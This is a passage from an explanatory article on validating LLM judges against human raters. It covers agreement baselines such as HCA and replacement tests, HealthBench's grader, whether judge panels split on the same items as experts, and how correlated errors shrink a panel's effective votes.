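HCA = sum of weight × (random distance − judge distance) ÷ sum of weight × (random distance − human distance).

Their worked example has three items and assumes that all five scores are equally common overall.

| Human scores | Human distance | Random distance | Weight | Judge's score | Judge distance |
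|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | – |

HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) ÷ (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. The third item drops out because the human scores are further apart than random scores would be.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a judge can score above 1. A judge that gave 5 to the first item and 4 to the second would have an HCA of 1.05, because a median score is usually closer to individual raters' scores than those scores are to one another. CodeVisionary reached 1.13 on readability, but that doesn't mean it understands readable code better than the students.

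GPT-4 scored 0.75 on what changed and 0.87 on why, while GPT-4-turbo ranged from 0.29 on the conciseness of Java summaries to 0.66 on the content adequacy of Python ones. The three later models scored between −0.32 and −0.42 on the conciseness of Java summaries, worse than random scoring. Severity alone could cause such a result, because HCA counts absolute distances and therefore penalizes a judge that is consistently one point stricter than humans on every item.

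HCA mostly measures performance on easy items. Contested messages are 50% of the data on "why" but carry only 17% of the weight. This weighting is sensible for ranking judges, but a hospital that wants to know how a judge handles disputed cases would learn little from HCA.

### Can the judge replace a human?

A gap is a measurement, and a team deciding whether to stop paying human raters also needs a rule for how large a gap it will accept. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether using the model is a reasonable alternative to recruiting another human. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

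1. Leave out one human. For each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining humans, and how closely the left-out human does.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out human, and the share on which the human does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the human's share, because human labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
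4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced human share.
5. Repeat for every human, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose there are 100 answers and three experts. The judge is closer than expert A to the other two experts on 15 answers, A is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 80% and A scores 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to score significantly above 65%, and it does (t = −2.5, where negative values favour the judge). With an allowance of 0.1, it would fail, because 80% is not significantly above 75%. If the judge does equally well against expert B, it passes the test at the 0.2 allowance, even though A and B were each closer to their colleagues more often than the judge was.

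Whether a judge passes therefore depends heavily on the allowance. Across ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model they examined passed with an allowance above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. A pass means that the judge is good enough given a stated price for human labour, not that it is as good as an expert.

It also gives little information about individual criteria unless each is tested separately. When the researchers pooled SummEval's four criteria, none of six models passed without examples in the prompt. When they tested each criterion separately, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. On a set of skin images, all the models tested passed on the colour criteria, such as whether a lesion has a bluish glow, but struggled with shape. In ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, all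 the models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine criteria.

Even a separate test can mislead when most items have the same label. Of the six models, Mistral 7B had the weakest overall correlation with SummEval's experts, at 0.12, yet it passed on consistency. The experts' majority score for consistency was 5 on 89% of summaries. Mistral also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave 5s only about 30% of the time. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass too, because it would tie with the left-out expert on nearly all of them. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that the few inconsistent summaries count as much in total as the many consistent ones.

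A successor removes the need for the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the judge's label, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this on many resampled sets of items. The judge passes if the researchers can be 95% sure that the loss in alpha is smaller than

0.1 × (1 − alpha among the humans).

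If the humans' alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's must be above 0.56 for the judge to pass. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 95 passed when each judge used its best prompt.

One of the 20 datasets, a collection of small photographs, has known correct labels, so it can show whether the judges that pass the test are also the accurate ones. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works on a task with clear answers, but such a dataset can't show how well the test works on criteria like tone or empathy.

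A pass means less when humans hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows as their agreement falls. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once the humans' alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, a condition to check separately for each criterion. The test also cannot detect an error that the judge shares with the humans.

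Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ask a different question, whether a judge would blend in among human raters. Three people and 54 models scored 1,994 answers for accuracy against a reference answer, as 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the humans' average. The researchers then calculated

z = (judge's average kappa with each human − average kappa between humans) ÷ standard deviation of the kappas between humans.

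A judge counts as "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

With three humans, the standard deviation is calculated from only three kappas, so it is an unreliable unit of measurement. The test also becomes easier to pass when the human kappas are more spread out. If they are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, a judge with an average of 0.78 gets a z of −1.2 and fails, but if they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a judge with an average of only 0.73 gets −0.9 and passes.

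The published z-scores are also inconsistent with the reported human average. Han and colleagues give that average as a kappa of 0.801, so Llama 3.1 70B, with a kappa of 0.798, should have a slightly negative z-score, but its published score is +0.61. The z-scores fit a human average of about 0.78, so the labels are doubtful for judges near the cut-offs. The "super-consistent" label is also less strange than it sounds, because any judge that usually gives the consensus answer will tend to agree with individual humans more than they agree with each other. The study covers only one criterion and pools six datasets, so a judge that passes may still agree poorly with humans on other criteria or on one of the six datasets.

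### HealthBench's grader

OpenAI's validation of the HealthBench grader shows how hard published figures are to compare. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts, and physicians agreed with each other 55–75% of the time. These figures are on different scales, so they don't show that the grader is near the top of the human range. Macro F1 averages over the two verdicts, not over the 34 criteria, so a criterion with few verdicts hardly affects it.

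A rough conversion is possible. If the grader says "met" as often as the physicians do, 77% of the time, a macro F1 of 0.709 corresponds to about 79% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.42, while guessing at the same rate would give a macro F1 of 0.50. With the physicians' split rate of 22.5%, one physician scored against another would have a macro F1 of about 0.68. On this estimate, the grader agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. (The split rate also implies that physicians agree on about 77% of cells. That is above OpenAI's range, so the two analyses probably count agreement differently.)

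This estimate covers all the criteria together, so the grader could still be well below physicians on particular ones. The replacement tests would help little, because Omar and colleagues require at least three human labels per item and most cells have only two. HealthBench's data do allow a pairwise comparison on each criterion, with the grader and one physician both scored against the other physician.

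### Which humans?

All these baselines depend on who supplied the labels. The gap Narayanan found between SummEval's experts and crowdworkers appears on every criterion, not just on average.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
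| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Qwen2.5-32B looks useless as a judge when measured against the crowdworkers' scores. A more capable judge would not help, since the experts' average scores predict the crowdworkers' scores no better than Qwen2.5-32B does. Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

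Checking that the human labels are reliable does not reveal the problem. Reliability is the correlation to expect between a panel's average scores and those of another panel of the same size and kind. If r is the correlation between two single raters, a panel of k raters has

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The five crowdworkers agreed with each other about as well as the three experts did, but they were consistently measuring something else. For coherence, r is 0.56 among the experts and 0.49 among the crowdworkers, which gives reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. Differences between the 16 summarization systems explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' average scores, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The news article explained more of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, 11–16%. Their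 labels are therefore nearly worthless for comparing summarization systems.

Narayanan doesn't identify the cause and points out that the comparison can't prove that the experts are right. The experts' correlation of 0.93 on consistency is also probably higher than three independent experts would achieve, because they could see each other's scores in the second round. A judge with a lower correlation may therefore be falling short of an expert who has already seen colleagues' scores.

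Smaller differences can exist within a single panel. Omar and colleagues tested judges on conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in every group. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed against the Latinx raters. A judge can fail this kind of test simply because there are too few labels to be sure, so the failures don't prove that these models misjudge what Latinx raters consider unsafe. But passing against the whole pool doesn't rule out that they do.

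## Do judges split over the same answers as human experts?

A panel of AI judges can match experts as closely as another expert would and still be unanimous about the answers that divide the experts. This matters when people use splits among judges to decide which answers humans should check. Contested answers are common. On every criterion in the three datasets that He and colleagues re-analysed, human raters fell short of high consensus on more than a third of the items. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether judges split over the same items as experts do, partly because they measure different things.

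### Measuring a split

For yes-or-no labels, the best measure of disagreement is usually D, the share of rater pairs that differ, because its expected value doesn't depend on the size of the panel. Some studies instead use Gini impurity, which is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of "met" votes. For a panel of n raters, Gini impurity equals D × (n − 1) ÷ n, so it is a third lower than D with three raters and 8% lower with 13.

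Entropy works with any number of labels:

entropy = −(sum of p × log2 p over the labels).

A two-to-one vote has a D of 0.67, a Gini impurity of 0.44 and an entropy of 0.92. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) divides the entropy by log2 of the number of models, so that 1 means every model chose a different label. With nine judges and only two labels, this measure is at most about 0.31, so a low value may only reflect the small number of labels.

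On ordered scales, researchers can take the average difference between pairs of scores, or the average size of the residuals from a Rasch model, which are the gaps between the judges' scores and the scores the model predicts. The two measures can rank answers in opposite orders, because judges can agree on a score the model didn't predict. Suppose the model predicts that three judges will give each of two answers a 3. If they all give the first answer a 1, the average residual is 2, but the average difference between pairs is 0. If they give the second answer a 2, a 3 and a 4, the average residual is only 0.67, but the average difference is 1.33.

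### Counting the splits that coincide

The first step is to compare dissent rates on each criterion, which is easy and shows whether one panel finds a criterion much more contentious than the other does. But two panels with equal rates may still split over different answers. Suppose a panel of experts and a panel of AI judges label the same 200 answers on one criterion, and each panel splits on 40. If their splits were unrelated, the panels would both split on 8 of the same answers on average (40 × 40 ÷ 200).

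| | 10 splits coincide | 32 splits coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both panels split | 10 | 32 |
| Only the experts split | 30 | 8 |
| Only the judges split | 30 | 8 |
| Neither panel splits | 130 | 152 |
| Experts' dissent rate where judges split | 25% | 80% |
| Experts' dissent rate where judges are unanimous | 19% | 5% |
| Correlation | 0.06 | 0.75 |

The correlation is the phi coefficient:

phi = (both × neither − only experts × only judges) ÷ √(experts split × experts unanimous × judges split × judges unanimous).

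In the first column, this is (10 × 130 − 30 × 30) ÷ (40 × 160) = 0.06. Chance would often produce an overlap of 4 to 12, so an overlap of 10 is no evidence of a connection. In the second column, if a team sent people only the answers that divided the judges, it would catch 32 of the 40 contested answers.

Phi is better than kappa here because kappa also penalizes the judges for splitting more or less often than the experts, which is a separate question. Kohli prefers phi for a similar reason when comparing judges' errors. Even phi can't reach 1 if the dissent rates differ. If the judges split on 20 answers and the experts split on those plus 20 more, phi is 0.67.

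The calculation should use one criterion at a time. Suppose both panels split on 40% of answers for tone and 5% for dosage, but within each criterion their splits are unrelated. With equal numbers of answers, pooling the two criteria gives a correlation of 0.18, only because both panels split more often on tone than on dosage.

### Borderline answers and noisy panels

Some answers would divide almost any panel. Suppose a fifth of the answers are borderline, and each expert and judge has a 50% chance of saying "met" on those and a 95% chance on the rest. A panel of three would then split on 75% of the borderline answers and 14% of the others. Across all answers, the correlation between the experts' splits and the judges' would be 0.30, even though the splits are unrelated within each group.

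Whether that 0.30 should count depends on the purpose. It is useful to a clinic choosing answers to review, because the judges' splits help identify borderline answers. A researcher who wants to know whether judges and experts struggle with the same things, apart from borderline quality, should compare answers of similar quality, either within bands of average scores or by using residuals.

When labels are yes-or-no, the researcher needs a separate measure of quality, such as other raters' scores, to group answers into quality bands. The votes used to measure disagreement can't also set the bands, because their average already shows whether the panel split. With three raters, the panel split if the average is one third or two thirds, and otherwise it agreed.

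The example also shows how high an overlap anyone could reasonably expect. A second panel of three experts, working in exactly the same way as the first, would also have a correlation of only 0.30 with it. Whether three people happen to split is partly luck, so the overlap between two human panels is the right ceiling for judges, just as a held-out human is the right baseline for agreement. A standard correction from psychometrics allows for the noise:

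corrected overlap = observed correlation ÷ √(overlap between two expert panels × overlap between two judge panels).

If the observed correlation is 0.15, two expert panels reach 0.30 and two judge panels reach 0.60, the corrected overlap is 0.35.

Few datasets have enough experts per item to form two separate panels. Most cells in HealthBench have two physicians, and SummEval has three experts, which is too few. The commit messages have six raters each, who could be split into two panels of three.

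### When the panel is one judge

Some teams have only one judge and want to treat its repeated runs as a panel. Many run it at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, so the runs hardly differ even though another verdict may have been almost as likely. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) ran three judges three times each at this setting. Agreement between the runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

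The probabilities that the model assigns to each label may reveal that uncertainty. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) measures how concentrated they are:

concentration = 1 − entropy ÷ log(number of labels),

with the entropy in the same units as the logarithm. On a set of sentences that people had labelled for media bias, human agreement rose with concentration for two models, Luna and Sonnet 5. For a third, Qwen3-32B, the relationship was weaker and didn't rise steadily.

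Another option is to ask the model what proportion of people would say yes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared this with drawing ten answers at a higher temperature, across 120 pairs of otherwise identical set-ups. The texts came from tasks such as detecting hate speech and choosing the more helpful chatbot reply. In 95% of the comparisons, the stated proportion better predicted which texts would divide people.

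Ni and colleagues score such predictions in two ways. They correlate the predicted variance, p × (1 − p), with the human variance, where p is the share of people who say yes. They also average the distance between the predicted and actual shares. Either measure can mislead if used alone. If 20% of people say yes and the model predicts 80%, the variance is exactly right but the predicted majority is wrong. If 33% say yes to one text and 40% to another, a model that predicts 40% and 33% has a smaller average error (7 points) than one that predicts 15% and 40% (9 points), but only the second model correctly predicts which text is more divisive.

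Models trained to reason towards a single verifiable answer did worse on the most divisive texts. They came closer to the proportions of human answers than comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Rewarding one correct answer may teach a model to ignore legitimate alternatives. The models tested were from the DeepSeek-R1 generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What divides physicians

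Borgohain and Mariathas examined what predicts a split between physicians in HealthBench. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the physicians' verdicts and the individual physician for 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. The criterion accounted for only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in whether physicians split, depending on the measure and the statistical model.

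The criterion is therefore a fairly good predictor of whether a reply will pass but a very poor predictor of whether physicians will disagree over it. If a judge panel matched the physicians' dissent rate on every criterion but otherwise split at random, its overlap with them would be only about 0.04. Almost all of any useful overlap would have to come from differences between individual replies within a criterion.

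Most of the obvious explanations for the physicians' splits failed. No pair among the 26 medical specialties differed significantly, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the dissent rate by 0.06 percentage points. A model using simple features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, had an AUC of 0.58, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen split cell above a randomly chosen unanimous one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Numerical representations of the full text predicted the splits no better than guessing.

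Quality mattered more. Physicians split on 38.5% of cells in the lowest quality band, where fewer than half of the verdicts were "met", and on 1.9% of cells where more than 94% were "met". Part of this pattern arises because the same verdicts determine both the quality score and the split. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the overlapping verdicts, quality explained 3.0% of the variation, down from 8.3%.

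The clearest finding concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some prompts according to the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cells | Physicians split | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

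Medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, possibly because physicians can agree that a reply should acknowledge an open medical question but disagree about how it should handle a patient who hasn't mentioned their age or medication. Fuller prompts might therefore reduce dissent, though not by much, since these tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation.

The large unexplained share of the variance is only an upper limit on how much the particular reply matters, because some of it may be chance. If every cell had the same 22.5% chance of a split, no feature could predict which ones would split, and all of the variance would be unexplained. No physician graded the same cell twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from passing ones. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined atypical breast tissue repeated their own diagnosis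 only 53% of the time.

The analysis includes no judge panel, but it suggests a simple way to test one. Physicians split about twice as often when a prompt lacks context, and AI judges should too if they find the same things difficult.

### Seventeen small judges and 1,600 summaries

Cong and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of difficulty between judges and people. They gave the SummEval summaries to 17 open models from six families, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. Each model scored all four criteria from 1 to 5 at a temperature of zero. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the judges and another to the eight humans, then calculated each cell's residual hardness, the average size of its residuals.

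The two panels' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37. For residual hardness, the correlation was 0.28 by summary and 0.145 by cell. Judges and humans agreed to some extent about which summaries were good, but hardly at all about which cells were hard to score.

The researchers then called a cell "hard" for a panel if its residual hardness was above that panel's median. They also published how many cells were hard for the judges but not for the humans. The last two columns of this table follow from those counts.

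| Criterion | Hard for humans | Hard for judges | Gap in points | Hard only for judges | Expected if unrelated | Correlation (phi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% | +23.9 | 35.7% | 36.8% | 0.05 |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% | −22.5 | 12.1% | 14.9% | 0.12 |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% | −1.4 | 22.3% | 23.7% | 0.06 |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% | −0.1 | 23.4% | 25.0% | 0.06 |

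Fluency is a real case of the problem in the example with 200 answers. Each panel found 48.9% of the cells hard, but the two sets of cells were nearly unrelated. The overlap is weak within every criterion, so the large gaps on consistency and coherence aren't the main reason for the low overall correlation.

The gaps are also relative, because the cutoff for a hard cell is its own panel's median. Half of each panel's cells therefore count as hard, and a surplus on one criterion requires a deficit elsewhere. Consistency was unusually hard for judges compared with the other three criteria, but this doesn't mean that judges were less reliable on it than people were.

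Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is hard for AI judges because it requires checking each statement against the article, while people apply more varied standards to coherence. This explanation fits the results of a model that predicted which cells were hard only for judges, where the numbers of digits and negations were among the strongest predictors for consistency. The model's predictions were weak, with an AUC of 0.63 across all criteria and a high of 0.72 for relevance.

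The human panel combined three experts with five crowdworkers, whose scores are almost unrelated to the experts', and some of the judges were very small. Either could have distorted the results, so the researchers also compared the experts alone with the seven judges that had at least 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness by cell was still only 0.09, and the gap on consistency was 26.2 points.

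Other checks gave similar results. Fitting all the raters in one model raised the cell-level correlation to 0.17, and removing raters who fitted the model poorly lowered it to 0.11. The panels were still only weakly related after adding a term for raters who are strict on one particular criterion (rank correlation 0.12).

A more serious problem is that residual hardness isn't the same as dissent. The Rasch model gives each summary a single level of quality, so the cells of an accurate but incoherent summary can count as hard even if all 17 judges agree on every score.

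The researchers' check suggests that this matters more for judges than for people. They compared the hardness of each cell with how closely the raters agreed on it, giving partial credit for near misses. For humans, the rank correlation was between −0.83 and −0.87, depending on the criterion, so hard cells were nearly always ones the raters disagreed on. For judges, it was only between −0.37 and −0.62. On some of the cells that were "hard" for judges, the judges probably agreed with each other and the model was wrong.

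The expert data also limit how strong the correlation could be. The experts had already reconsidered their largest differences after seeing each other's scores, and hardness is a noisy measure with only three experts. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the result. If two such expert panels had an overlap of 0.30 and two judge panels 0.80, correcting the 0.09 correlation for noise would raise it only to about 0.19.

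The study uses one dataset, one prompt and models of at most 14 billion parameters. It is good evidence that small judges can rank summaries much as experts do while finding different cells hard to score, but not that today's strongest judges do the same.

### Political texts and riddles

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found the opposite pattern. Three doctoral students and 13 models labelled 100 texts for each of 14 tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text was about taxes. The students, who were also the researchers, followed the same written rules as the models and didn't discuss difficult cases.

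The models were about three times as divided on texts that split the students as on texts that didn't. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the models' average Gini impurity was 0.075 when the students were unanimous and 0.250 when they split. On the other seven tasks, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. A vote of 11 to 2 gives an impurity of 0.26, so a typical vote on the contested texts still had a clear winner.

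Results on contested items can be misleading when the same people choose the items and label them. The researchers avoided this by having two students identify the contested texts and comparing the models with a third. In the first group of tasks, the models agreed with the third student on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of contested ones. In the second group, the figures were about 81% and 65%. A further group of 165 crowdworkers also disagreed with each other more often on the texts that had divided the models.

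*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes the largest human check of this kind. The benchmark consists of riddles that native speakers wrote for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored models' answers to the riddles. For 4,018 of those answers, two native speakers also scored them independently.

When the two judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the two people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed (about 3.2%). On the full four-point scale, which scores partly correct answers and admissions of ignorance separately, the people disagreed 39% of the time when the judges did, 5.1 times the rate when the judges agreed.

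A ratio of 8.4 is compatible with only a modest correlation between the judges' splits and people's, because splits are rare. If the judges disagreed on 5% of the answers, the correlation (phi) would be about 0.25, and they would have split on 31% of the answers that divided people. If they disagreed on 10%, phi would be 0.31 and the share 48%. In either case, people agreed with each other on 73% of the answers that divided the judges, and a team that used only the judges' splits to choose answers for review would miss more than half of the answers that divided people.

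The figures also pool riddles from many communities. Agreement between the two people ranged from a kappa of 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda. If the judges also found some languages harder, part of the overlap would come from the language rather than the individual answer.

A third study, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), points in the same direction. People and models answered questions about court opinions and could choose "hard to say". The models were less certain about questions on which three human annotators agreed less. This evidence is useful because it doesn't require a panel, but a model can also choose "hard to say" for reasons unrelated to what divides people.

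### Three bar examiners and 26 judges

Akarajaradwong and colleagues provide a counterexample from Thailand's bar exam. Three examiners trained by the country's Bar Council scored essays by five participants on three questions, for a total of 15 participant-question pairs. They scored from 0 to 10, using the official rules and a model answer. Twenty-six AI judges received the same material.

Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading judges. Nearly all of the gap came from three essays on the same question. Without them, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. The table shows those three essays and, for contrast, the one the three judges disagreed on most.

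| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Contested 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Contested 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Judges' widest split | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The three contested essays reached the right conclusion but failed to cite the section of the law that decided the case. The rules give a correct answer 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but they don't explain how to treat this omission. Of the three examiners, only Examiner A considered it fatal. Like the examiners, all three judges noticed the missing section in all three essays. They mostly chose a middle category, "acceptable", which none of the examiners had chosen for the first essay.

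In the published scores, the range of the examiners' scores and the range of the three judges' scores have a correlation of −0.36 across the 15 cells. With so few cells, this isn't significantly different from zero, but it gives no sign that disagreement among the judges would have helped anyone find the essays the examiners disagreed on.

Scores varied more in the larger panel, where the 26 judges' averages for the three contested essays ranged from 2.3 to 8.5. Still, 22 of them averaged 5 or more, close to the two lenient examiners, and no judge consistently applied the strict reading. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to Examiner A on these essays, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, but its scores on the other essays had little in common with A's.

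Choosing judges by their agreement with the examiners' average would favour the lenient reading further, because two of the three examiners held it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues regard both readings as legitimate, so a judge chosen this way could look reliable without reflecting the third qualified examiner's opinion.

This study is very small. The three contested essays amount to one dispute about one omission, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The study shows that judges can miss a split among experts, but not how often they do.

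### Why the results differ

The studies differ first in what they remove before comparing the panels. Cong and colleagues subtract the effect of each summary's overall quality, which removes part of the overlap caused by borderline answers. The studies of political texts and riddles do not. Many political texts clearly have nothing to do with the topic, and many answers to riddles are clearly wrong, so both panels will be unanimous about them. Counting splits in SummEval without this subtraction, using the same 17 judges and the same experts, would show how much of the difference in results comes from this choice.

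Small models don't always produce a weak overlap, which makes model size a less convincing explanation. The panel in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* included several small open models, and Cong and colleagues also used two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, as judges. Stronger models might still do better on SummEval.

The task may matter more. Whether a text is about taxes, or whether an answer solves a riddle, is usually a fairly definite question, and the difficulty often lies in the text. A score from 1 to 5 for coherence depends more on the rater's own standards, which an AI judge has no access to. The bar exam fits this explanation too, since the examiners agreed about what was in the essays but differed over how heavily to penalize an omission.

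There is some experimental evidence that vague rules cause disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* rewrote the instructions for a task on which the students had an alpha of only 0.27, adding clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. When everyone labeled the same texts again, alpha among the students rose to 0.64. Several of the recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, though Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

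The students may have improved partly because they wrote the new rules themselves and had seen the texts before. That can't explain the models' gains, which suggests that the old instructions were part of the problem. But the experiment covered one task and measured how well models agreed with people. It doesn't show that the vague instructions had divided the models over the same texts as the students. As in the bar exam, judges may all fill a gap in the rules in the same way.

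## What does agreement among the judges themselves show?

A panel will be unanimous if every judge fills a gap in the rubric in the same way, so how far its agreement can be trusted depends on whether the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose three judges each judge 80% of answers correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of answers and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is right more than 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, every verdict is unanimous and only 80% are right. Labels from outside the panel are needed to tell whether a panel that never splits is always right or shares every error.

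### Error correlation and effective votes

To measure how much judges share their mistakes, researchers compare each verdict with a human label and record a 1 if the two differ and a 0 if they match. The error correlation of two judges is the correlation (phi) between their lists of 0s and 1s. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 answers. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 9 answers. If both are wrong on 17, the error correlation is (0.17 − 0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.38.

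For a panel of k judges,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation),

where the mean covers all pairs of judges. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys. Averaging k independent votes divides their random variation by k, and averaging correlated votes reduces it by less. The formula gives the number of independent votes that would reduce it equally. If the correlation is 0, k judges are worth k votes, and if it is 1, they are worth one.

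Kohli applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation would hardly help, because the result can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The judges had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli simulated how often the panel's majority vote would be correct if the judges had kept their individual error rates but voted independently. The simulation allowed for higher error rates on the pairs that divided people. The simulated majority was correct about 94% of the time, and the real one 72.0%. The gap was smaller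 on three other sets of 1,000 items.

| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
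| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did better than the panel on three of the four tasks, but a team would need correct labels to identify it. Weighting the judges by accuracy or estimating their error rates statistically closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

On the first task, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs. They were right on 290 of these (90.9%) and wrong on 29. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never be unanimously wrong. On another 22 pairs, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels.

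On many of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, the judges had sided with a large minority of people. An average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer on these pairs, and on 43% of them the most common human label had less than half the votes. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, since the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

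Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three tasks with 100 human labels. This comparison favors the humans because their own majority defines the correct answer, so most of them can't be wrong about the same pair, whereas all nine judges can. Kohli also simulates the ten people by drawing labels at random from the whole crowd. Three specialists who trained at the same hospital might share many more errors than ten strangers do.

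Dissent within Kohli's panel was only loosely related to human dissent. The rank correlation between the spread of the judges' votes and the spread of people's votes was 0.30. For the panel to match the human proportions, an average of 19% of the judges' votes would have had to change on the third of pairs that divided people least, and 35% on the third that divided them most. Some of that increase is due to chance, because nine people picked at random would also miss an even two-way split by about 14 points on average. A split among the judges was still a reason to doubt the majority, which was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

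### Does a more varied panel help?

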